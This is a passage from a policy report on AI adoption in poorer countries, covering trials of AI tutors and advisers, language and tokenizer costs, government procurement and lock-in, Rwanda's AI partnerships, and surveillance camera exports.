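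Three of the four speech recognition models listed there had between 5,000 and 6,400 downloads each, more than all the listed Sunflower models combined. Other developers seem to want help turning African speech into text more than they want another chatbot.

### Does better fit improve results?

Rawat and colleagues conclude from earlier projects in health, farming and education that an AI system's usefulness in poor places depends more on how well it suits local conditions than on how sophisticated it is. Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, is one of the few locally adapted systems that researchers have tested in a trial. It comes from Rising Academies, a school network, and takes pupils through more than 500 short lessons. When a pupil answers wrongly, Rori gives a hint and then a worked solution.

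In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned five of the network's schools in Ghana to use Rori and another six to carry on as usual. Pupils in the first group used Rori on a phone for an hour a week during their study period, on top of normal maths lessons. The researchers gave 477 pupils the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Scores rose by 5.13 points with Rori and 2.12 without it. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to an extra year of schooling. They put the running cost at about $5 per pupil.

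The trial has several weaknesses. The pupils with Rori got an extra hour of maths each week, and spending that hour with an exercise book might have produced some of the same gain. The researchers calculated statistical significance as if they had randomised individual pupils, which overstates how certain the results from 11 schools are. About 30% of the Rori group missed the final test, compared with 20% of the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. One of the researchers also works for Rising Academies. According to the AEA RCT Registry, staff visited the schools often to check that pupils were using Rori as planned, and government schools may not manage such frequent checks. A follow-up trial is meant to cover 45 schools and some 8,100 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*.

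Rori's adaptation was mostly about the phones that schools could afford, the pupils' level and a free slot in the timetable, and had little to do with language. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) offers some evidence that a general chatbot can work as well if teachers adapt it. Google and its partner Fab AI ran a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, a low-income country. In half of the 48 maths classes, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini's tutoring feature for about half their lessons over eight weeks. Teachers had a day's training, then set the objectives and wrote the opening prompts.

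Those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside organisation wrote and scored the tests, which reduces concern about Google's involvement. The two trials used different tests and pupils, so they can't show whether Rori is better than Gemini, but they suggest that a school may need good lesson plans more than its own model.

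Gemini helped the strongest pupils most. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started above average, which implies that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Google's researchers suspect that weak reading and digital skills held some pupils back.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp. On average it changed nothing, while strong businesses did about 15% better and weak ones about 8% worse. Owners of weaker businesses tended to ask about harder problems. WhatsApp was the right channel and GPT-4 writes fluently, but these owners got general advice that they could not check or could not afford to carry out. Better local documents might have helped them, though a human adviser who could look at the shop would probably have helped more.

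Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested a language model in two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, read the model's comments and could then change the plan. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients. Doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who saw the same patients in the clinic found little or no improvement. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more illness.

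One possible reason is that the model learned mostly from medicine in rich countries, where a precautionary test is cheap and the mix of diseases is different. The study doesn't prove this. If so, developers could give the model local disease rates and a list of the tests each clinic can do, much as TB programmes calibrate X-ray software on local patients. The doctors who only read the notes would have missed the problem, so developers have to test a tool where people will use it to know whether it fits.

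### Do people use AI less if it lacks their language?

The best evidence that language affects adoption comes from Microsoft. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) classified countries by how much online text exists in their dominant language. In countries where that language had very little, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% in all other countries.

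Most of that gap has other causes, because the countries with low-resource languages are also poorer. When the researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, the gap fell from 11.4 to 2.1 percentage points. They describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 is about a fifth of the 10% who use AI. Measured against the 12.1% they would expect without the language problem, it is 17%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) names Malawi and Laos as examples.

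The estimate is uncertain. The main method gave a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods tried could not rule out zero. Few countries with well-resourced languages are as poor as Malawi, so the comparison depends heavily on those few. The adjustment also leaves out schooling. If less educated countries tend to have low-resource languages, some of the effect attributed to language could be due to education. Microsoft's usage figures for many African countries are regional averages, which don't show differences between neighbours.

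The country labels are also a problem. The study classes Benin as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, though French is the official language of both and many people in each speak it poorly or not at all. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data on second languages are scarce, but report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, with users in 227 countries and territories. Users in Asia and Africa wrote in English far more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest, particularly where models performed badly in the local languages. Some presumably switched to English to get better answers. Others may belong to the educated minority who are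 online and already use English for work.

The data leave out people who gave up early, because Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. A woman who asked one question in Chichewa, got a nonsensical answer and never came back would not appear. The study therefore shows how people who kept using a chatbot coped with its language problems, but it probably understates how many people those problems drove away.

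Schoolwork was the most common use in two thirds of countries, and more so in poorer ones. Secondary schools in much of Africa teach in English or French, so pupils may want help in the languages chatbots handle best. Local languages probably matter less to the young people who use AI now than to the farmers and parents who don't. That could be why ChatGPT spread so widely despite its patchy language support, and why RAND found that the number of languages a company claims to support did little to explain which country's chatbots people used.

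### Will general models make local ones unnecessary?

One argument against local models is that general ones are improving so fast that any local advantage will soon disappear. Sunbird's test partly supports this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 0.054 higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, when translating into English, and 0.066 higher when translating from English. Another gain of that size would put a general model level with or ahead of the 2025 version of Sunflower in both directions. Specialising can also make a model worse. *AFRILANGTUTOR*, a 2026 study of AI language tutors, found that models adapted to African languages did worse than the general models they came from, though their extra training had not prepared them for the task, which was teaching African languages to English speakers.

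The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages and found that every model still did better in English on average. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic nearly as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translation was much harder. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, the strongest models the report names, are well behind what Google and OpenAI now sell, so the current gap is probably smaller, though these results can't show by how much.

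Small local models have also done well against small general models. The South African start-up Vambo AI built MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch for 12 African languages, including Hausa, Setswana and Nigerian Pidgin (Whitehead, 2026, *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*). Udinmwen (2026), in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, reports that it beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba eight times its size on a language benchmark. At about 12 billion parameters, those would be the companies' small models, not their best. The result still matters for people with weak internet connections, because a model of MORENA's size can run on modest hardware. Tether, a cryptocurrency company, has released translation models for 19 African languages that work offline on a phone (Whitehead, 2026, *Tether Releases Open Offline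 Translation Models for 19 African Languages*).

Even a general model that writes a language well may cost more to use in that language than in English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counts how many tokens the same text needs in different languages. The table gives some of its figures as multiples of the English count.

| Language | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
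| Swahili | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Yoruba | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Zulu | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Amharic | 7.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Text in Amharic, which has its own script, costs an OpenAI customer more than seven times as much as the same text in English. Gemma 4 reduces that ratio to two and a half. It also needs fewer tokens than Qwen 3 in all five languages compared, which gives African developers another reason to prefer it. General models can become cheaper for African languages, but only if their makers redesign the tokenizer.

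The case against separate local models is fairly strong for Swahili and Hausa, which each have tens of millions of speakers, but much weaker for Dopadhola, for speech, and for phones that are often offline. Building a large general assistant from scratch looks like the worst investment, since it would have to compete with ChatGPT on knowledge as well as language. Further training an existing model is a better investment, because when Google or Alibaba publishes a stronger open-weight model, Sunbird can train it on the same Ugandan text for a few hundred dollars of computing. Each trained model will be out of date within a year or two, but the scanned books and radio transcripts will still be useful.

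### Malawi and the ownership of language data

Donors have begun to pay for that kind of material. In 2026, the LINGUA Africa programme chose 26 projects to fund, covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). In June 2026, the World Bank, with support from the Gates Foundation, launched an initiative to bring Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*).

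Malawi's language data trust is meant to settle who may use the Chichewa recordings being collected. In a data trust, contributors such as broadcasters, publishers and ordinary speakers hand control of their data to trustees, who decide who may use it and on what terms. The trustees could, for example, let Malawian universities and start-ups use the recordings free, charge foreign companies, and refuse anyone who wanted to clone a speaker's voice. Without a trust, a radio station would have to negotiate with a company like Google by itself, or might find that someone had copied its archive without asking.

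A trust has the most power before it shares its recordings, because once a company has trained a model on them, the trustees can't easily remove them. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it also gets what it learned from the recordings. The trustees also can't charge very much. Sunbird's chief executive thinks big companies ignore Ugandan languages because they aren't profitable, and the same may be true of Chichewa. If the trustees set the price too high, Chichewa could stay out of the chatbots that Malawians already use.

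## How do governments choose AI systems, and can they switch later?

Some governments become customers of AI companies without quite deciding to. By the time officials sign a contract, a free pilot, a donor or their own staff may already have determined which system they will use.

Governments could be very large customers of AI. Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries averages 13% of GDP, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026). Much of that total must be Chinese spending, and AI still makes up a small share of the total.

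### How AI enters a ministry

*Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report based on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories, concludes that many of the most important decisions about AI happen outside AI policy, in procurement offices, vendor contracts, software updates and the informal choices of civil servants. All eleven had joined a UNDP programme on AI safety, so their officials had probably thought about these issues more than most. They also include Trinidad and Tobago, a high-income country. But UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), which draws on 26 national assessments, also describes AI reaching public systems through purchases, vendors' platforms and sector programmes.

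The table simplifies the main routes.

| How AI arrives | Who effectively chooses it | When anyone compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive tender | A procurement committee | Before signing |
| Free pilot | The vendor, and the office that says yes | After staff have come to rely on it, if at all |
| Agreement with an AI company | A minister and the company | Seldom |
| Donor project | The donor and its contractor | When the contractor designs the project |
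| Software update | The existing supplier | Never, unless the contract requires notice |
| Staff using chatbots | Each official | Whenever an official tries another one |

Governments may compare suppliers badly even in a tender, the one route designed for comparison. Many agencies buy off-the-shelf AI without the expertise to judge vendors' claims or prices, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. They may also have few suppliers to compare. Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister in the Maldives, an upper-middle-income country, says in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a small state buying an identity system may find only two credible vendors, and that its contract is negligible to them.

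A free pilot can settle which vendor wins a government contract before bidding opens. As staff use the system, it accumulates records of their questions, settings and connections to other software, which a rival would have to replace. This happens outside the purchasing rules, and the World Bank's *Governments as Users* (2026), a chapter of its World Development Report, warns that when the formal contract comes, the choice of vendor is already made "in all but name".

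AI features added through software updates bypass purchasing rules. ICTworks, summarising research on humanitarian organisations, reports that AI features most often reach them through a supplier's update or add-on to a product they already own. *Buyer beware*, by the digital rights group Access Now, describes an American non-profit whose chatbot began giving vulnerable people misleading answers after an update switched on unexpected AI features. Ministries buy much of the same kind of office and customer-service software, so they probably face the same problem, though the research did not cover them.

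### Officials who use their own accounts

*Generative AI in Developing Countries* (Nguyen Duy, Ruangthamsing and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 civil servants in a provincial government in Vietnam, a lower-middle-income country in the year to June 2026. Staff had begun using chatbots on their own initiative. Their offices had no AI strategy and little money for subscriptions, so people often used free or personal accounts. The government promoted digital technology but had no clear rules on confidential data, and nobody knew who would be responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers argue that officials who avoided AI under these conditions were acting rationally, not simply out of fear of technology.

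Twenty-five interviews in one province can't show how common this is. In a larger survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, over 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively (Castro, 2026, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*). Google sponsored the survey, and India was the only lower-income country in it. The World Bank cites another survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, in which 44% had used AI tools for work and 9% had received guidance.

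Staff's informal use of chatbots affects what governments buy later. If most of a ministry's staff already write letters with ChatGPT, they will need extra training to use a different chatbot and will complain about it more. Their old conversations are also in personal accounts, so the ministry cannot check them for leaks of citizens' data or copy them to a new system. The companies with the most popular free versions therefore have an advantage in government sales that they did not have to win in a tender.

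### What governments told the World Bank

The best evidence on how lower-income governments manage AI comes from a World Bank survey, which Timothy Lundy and colleagues analysed in *How Is Government Using Artificial Intelligence?*, a background paper for the Bank. The Bank approached authorities in 129 economies, and digital agencies in 57 answered the main questions, including 12 in low-income economies and 12 in lower-middle-income ones. Agencies already working with AI had more reason to reply, so the survey probably makes governments' management of AI look better than it is.

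Governments at every income level mostly begin with off-the-shelf tools for drafting, sorting and managing documents. Worldwide, the barrier they reported most often was the quality and availability of their own data. For example, a tax office cannot train software to spot suspicious returns if half its returns are on paper. Agencies also said they lacked skilled people. The World Bank thinks many of them misunderstand this problem, because a ministry mainly needs people who know how clerks work and can test a vendor's claims, and seldom needs someone who can train a model.

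None of the twelve low-income governments gave civil servants official access to generative AI. Of the twelve lower-middle-income governments, six gave no access and four had licences for the whole organisation. Across both groups, 17% had formal guidelines for using generative AI and 48% were drafting them.

More than half of these lower-income governments had no way to evaluate how their AI systems performed, and 80% had either no methods or only basic ones, which meant monitoring the rollout and counting users. At Penda Health in Nairobi, such counts would have shown heavy use of the AI tool, but not that clinicians seldom followed its advice in full or whether patients were better off.

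Training might help officials choose AI systems more carefully, but it can also just make them more enthusiastic. The World Bank describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which AI training made deputy ministers more supportive of using AI in policy and more likely to allocate money to digitalisation. Their untrained subordinates also became more supportive. The trial measured support for AI and budget allocations, so it can't show whether these officials became better at rejecting bad products.

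### Rwanda's agreements

Rwanda has signed more agreements with AI companies and foundations than most poor countries have. It published a national AI policy in 2023 and is usually counted as the only low-income country with a published AI strategy, although Ethiopia approved an AI policy in 2024. The table lists the main agreements.

| Partner | What it promised | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| MIT RAISE and Day of AI, American education groups (2025) | Basic AI training for all school teachers | Over 5,000 teachers trained by the end of 2025 |
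| ALX and Anthropic (November 2025) | A course for up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants, then a year's use of Claude | The partners reported first-year results in November 2026 |
| OpenAI and the Gates Foundation (January 2026) | AI tools for 1,000 clinics in several African countries, starting in Rwanda | Target date of 2028 |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Help with health goals, tools for government programmers, more work in education | Runs for three years |
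| Efekta, a language-learning company (2026) | A one-year English course that uses AI | Expanded to over 90,000 teachers in October 2026 |

The teacher training has the clearest result. *In Rwanda, First Round of National Day of AI Training*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education, reports that researchers trained 150 master teachers in July 2025, who then taught others in every district. It gives the number of teachers reached but no information on what they learned. Efekta's figure, from Kennedy's (2026) *Efekta expands Rwanda ELT program, training over 90k teachers*, is also only a count, in this case of the people the course is meant to reach.

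The terms of the ALX agreement explain why a poor government would accept it. ALX, which trains young Africans for technology jobs, had built Chidi, a study assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic pays all of Chidi's model costs, and Rwanda provides policy support and access to schools but no money, according to Tech Labari's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*. Gifts do not normally go through a tender, so the government did not have to consider whether another company's assistant would suit Rwandan schools better.

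In *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, Rwanda's Ministry of Education said that "up to" 2,000 educators would take the course and that those who finished it would get a year of Claude. Three months later, Anthropic described the agreement as including 2,000 Claude Pro licences. At the list price of $20 a month, these are worth $480,000 for the year, though they cost Anthropic less to provide. They would cover roughly one teacher in 45, if Rwanda has about as many teachers as Efekta plans to reach. After the free year, a teacher who has built her lesson plans around Claude will have to pay a fifth or more of an average income, go back to the free version, or hope that someone renews the offer.

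There is little early evidence of success. ALX reported over 1,100 conversations with Chidi in its first two days and said nine out of ten users had positive experiences. Those users were ALX's own learners, and two days is too short to tell whether they kept using it. The three partners announced first-year results on 30 November 2026 (Whitehead 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*), but no independent evaluation seems to have appeared.

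Rwanda's February 2026 agreement with Anthropic is a memorandum of understanding, which usually states intentions without binding either side to pay for anything. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, lists the health goals as eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and deaths of mothers and newborns. Government programmers get Anthropic's tools, training and credit for using its models. Officials told The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that the agreement would strengthen safeguards on data protection. The programmers may matter most for Rwanda's future choices, because whatever they build with Claude during the agreement's three years will still run in government offices after the credit is gone, when the government has to pay for each request.

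OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to their Horizon 1000 project, or $50,000 per clinic. Bill Gates presented the project as a way to widen access to good care, according to Fortune (2026). At the $0.04 per patient that Penda Health paid, a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would spend only $400 a year on AI. Most of the $50,000 must therefore be for computers, connections, training and staff, unless the partners have valued the technology generously. The costs that remain after 2028 will mostly be the ordinary costs of running a clinic with computers.

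A government can lose a supplier because of financial trouble abroad. In 2020 Rwanda signed a ten-year agreement with the British company Babylon, whose Rwandan service, Babyl, let people consult nurses and doctors by phone and had more than two million registered users. Babyl closed in 2023 because Babylon ran out of money elsewhere, not because of a problem in Rwanda or an order from a foreign government.

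OpenAI and Anthropic are both now working on health in Rwanda. A ministry that tested both companies' systems on the same cases could use each company to bargain with the other. It would need someone in charge of the tests, and it would still depend on American companies that answer to the same government. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that the agency's AI safety work in Rwanda found a need for clearer coordination on AI risks and on what to do when something goes wrong.

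### Cameras and police

Governments choose differently when they want AI for their own security. "Safe city" systems connect street cameras to a police control room, and many include software that compares passing faces with a list of wanted people. Governments buy these systems mostly from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision, though Japanese, American, French and Israeli companies sell similar technology.

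*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, lists 1,636 international AI deals made between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. The paper uses deals because customs records do not show which imported cameras recognise faces. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies made 215. The Chinese lead was much larger in facial recognition, at 201 deals to 128.

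The four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition from China. These countries showed no such preference for American facial recognition or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so closer trade with China alone doesn't explain the purchases. They were especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions.

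A deal in this list counts the same whether it covers ten cameras or ten thousand, and governments keep some deals secret. The evidence on institutions is also only a correlation, because a ruler who is cracking down will probably both buy cameras and weaken the courts. The timing is more informative. Purchases cluster in years of protest, which Chinese salesmanship or cheap credit would not by themselves explain.

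Demand for AI surveillance comes from democracies as well as autocracies. Steven Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found the technology in 75 of 176 countries, with Chinese suppliers in 63 countries and American ones in 32. About 51% of advanced democracies used it, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Rich democracies can afford more technology, and governments that use surveillance cameras do not necessarily use them against opponents.

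Uganda bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from Huawei. After deadly protests in November 2020 over the arrest of opposition presidential candidate Bobi Wine, police said they were using the cameras to find suspects. A government that wants to identify protesters would consider such a system to be working well, even though the people it films might call it unsafe.

Governments that buy safe-city surveillance systems seem to ask for little proof that they reduce crime, which is their official benefit. Huawei said that its cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa had cut crime by 46% in the areas they covered. In 2019, CSIS compared this claim with Kenyan police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi in 2015 and a rise in Mombasa. CSIS had counted 73 Huawei safe-city agreements in 52 countries, so many governments had signed up despite weak evidence. Officials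 who value the control these systems give them will not want to switch, and citizens can't choose another police force.

### Why it is hard to leave

The model in an AI system is easier to replace than everything around it. Many AI companies accept requests in the same format, which OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes switch a service from one company's model to another's by changing an address and a password. This is much easier than replacing the equipment on a phone mast.

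The ministry's records can be harder to move. If a company has trained a closed model further on a ministry's documents, the retrained model stays on the company's machines, and a new supplier must start again from the documents. Search tools store each page as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and one company's program can't use another company's numbers. A new supplier would have to convert the pages again, but converting a million pages of 500 tokens each would have cost less than $100 at 2025 prices.

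A ministry that switches AI systems can lose the valuable corrections its staff have made. For example, clerks may have spent two years telling the old system that a certain village has two spellings or that a certain form is out of date. If the contract doesn't let the ministry export those corrections, the new system may repeat the same mistakes. Clerks have also learned which questions the old system answers badly, and the habits they formed around it may not suit the new one.

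Switching is also harder when a ministry's data, login system and databases all sit on one company's computers abroad. Google, Amazon and Microsoft announced in 2024 that they would stop charging customers to move their data out if they were leaving altogether, so that fee is no longer the main obstacle. But programs written for one company's database have to be rewritten to work with another's, and Shareef describes data in foreign clouds that a government cannot move without breaking a service its citizens rely on.

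An invented example shows what these costs are worth to a supplier. A land ministry pays $100,000 a year for an AI search tool. Moving to an equally good rival would cost $40,000 to extract the records, $80,000 to rebuild connections with other systems, $70,000 for testing and $50,000 for retraining, or $240,000 in all. If the ministry expects to need such a tool for four more years, the current supplier can charge up to

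$240,000 ÷ 4 = $60,000

a year more than the rival before leaving makes sense. If the original contract had required open formats and standard connections, and this had cut the first two costs to $20,000 together, the most the supplier could add would be $35,000 a year.

The testing cost would remain, and many lower-income governments can't do the tests at all. If the old model answers 90% of questions correctly and the new one 85%, the new one will still do at least as well on a 100-question test about one time in six. With 1,000 questions, that will almost never happen. A ministry without test questions and approved answers couldn't tell whether a new model was worse, so a cautious official will stay with her current supplier. The shortage of evaluation methods in the World Bank's survey is therefore a cause of lock-in.

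### Contracts, shared interfaces and joint buying

The World Bank recommends that contracts give the government ownership of the records, settings and corrections that build up in the system, and the right to take them away in a usable format. It also recommends that contracts avoid exclusivity, limit price rises and let the government hold a new tender. For identity checks, benefit decisions and security, it says the government should be able to replace the vendor or model without rebuilding everything else.

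A government can ask for these terms without waiting for parliament to pass regulation, and people in Trinidad and Tobago told UNDP that this made procurement useful. But a clause has little effect unless someone checks that it is followed, and a ministry that receives a system free may have no contract to put it in. The Bank therefore wants governments to apply purchasing discipline to pilots and donor projects too.

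A more ambitious remedy is a shared interface modeled on India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which a company owned by Indian banks launched in 2016. Before UPI, people with a mobile wallet could usually pay only others who used the same wallet. UPI gave every bank and payment app a common set of instructions for moving money, so a customer of one bank can use any app to pay someone at another. Customers can also switch apps the same day and keep their bank accounts.

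A government could build a gateway between its offices and the AI models they use. A clinic's software would send each question to the gateway, which would remove names, pass the question to an approved model, and keep a copy of the question, the answer and any correction. When a better or cheaper model became available, the ministry could switch to it by changing a setting in the gateway, and the clinics would notice little difference. MOSIP, the open-source identity software, uses a similar approach for scanners and databases.

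The comparison with UPI has limits. The Reserve Bank of India could make banks cooperate because it licenses them, but a lower-income country can make an American AI company follow its standard only as a condition of its own purchases. A transfer of 500 rupees is also the same through any app, while two models may answer the same question differently, so a gateway makes switching easier but doesn't make it safe. UPI hasn't prevented market concentration, either. Two apps, Google Pay and the Walmart-controlled PhonePe, handled more than 80% of UPI payments in 2024, and the operator had repeatedly postponed a rule that would cap each app's share at 30%. Customers can still leave these apps, which limits how badly the apps can treat them.

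Small countries could get better terms by buying together. Vota argues in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* (2026) that one country has no bargaining power against a big cloud company, while twenty negotiating jointly would have some. Shareef recommends the same for island states through their regional organisations. The World Bank points to Gavi, which pools poorer countries' demand for vaccines, and to Estonia, Finland and Iceland, which jointly own the software their public offices use to exchange data.

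Governments can buy vaccines jointly more easily than AI services, because children in Malawi and Laos need the same measles vaccine but their clinics use different languages, records and rules. Several health ministries may do better by jointly paying for what they have in common, such as a set of test cases and a standard contract, and then each choosing its own product.

Governments can also avoid the big cloud companies. UNDP has begun piloting AI-powered public services with DFINITY, a Swiss foundation that runs its own computing network (Sabin 2026, *UN agency and DFINITY launch sovereign AI pilots for governments*). Participating governments would depend on DFINITY's network, which is much smaller than Amazon's or Google's, so they would still need a way to switch providers.

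### Should a country build its own model?

Many politicians who call for "AI sovereignty" mean a national model, which a government pays for or endorses because it reflects the country's language, law and culture. The strongest reason to want one is that no foreign company or government can withdraw it. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A government can also use a national model without sending confidential records abroad. The engineers who build it learn to evaluate vendors' claims, the skill that ministries most lack.

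A ministry can get most of these benefits without a new model by running an open-weight model on computers in the country, though it would still need engineers. The remaining advantage of a national model is control over what goes into it, which a ruling party may value more than its citizens do.

The World Bank advises agencies with limited digital capacity not to build models, and even advanced ones to do so only for a few strategic purposes. It suspects that governments are drawn to national models because a launch is more visible to voters than years of tidying records. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, began its SEA-LION project intending to train models for South-East Asian languages from scratch, but switched to adapting open models as better ones became available. The Bank considers this a success because a modest early investment taught the team enough to change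 its approach.

Among lower-income countries, India has the best case for building its own models. In 2024 it approved a programme of about $1.25 billion for AI, including computing power and Indian models, and it has the engineers and hundreds of millions of users to justify the cost. Malawi lacks both the engineers and the users, and a national model there would depend on foreign chips and probably on donor funding.

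Free models do not remove the need for local capacity. The United Nations University found that open AI systems can still leave countries dependent on others when those countries lack shared computing power, the ability to evaluate systems locally and lasting funding for upkeep. UNDP takes a similar view of sovereignty, arguing that most countries should aim to be able to make their own choices within a global market rather than to be self-sufficient. By that standard, a health ministry with 1,000 tested questions, its own records and two engineers has more sovereignty than one with a national model it can't evaluate.

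Officials also have to want to use the national model. Nguyen Duy and colleagues write that Vietnam's strict data rules have encouraged Vietnamese developers to build models such as PhoGPT and ViGPT to fit local law and language. But when they describe officials trying AI tools, the tools are ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.
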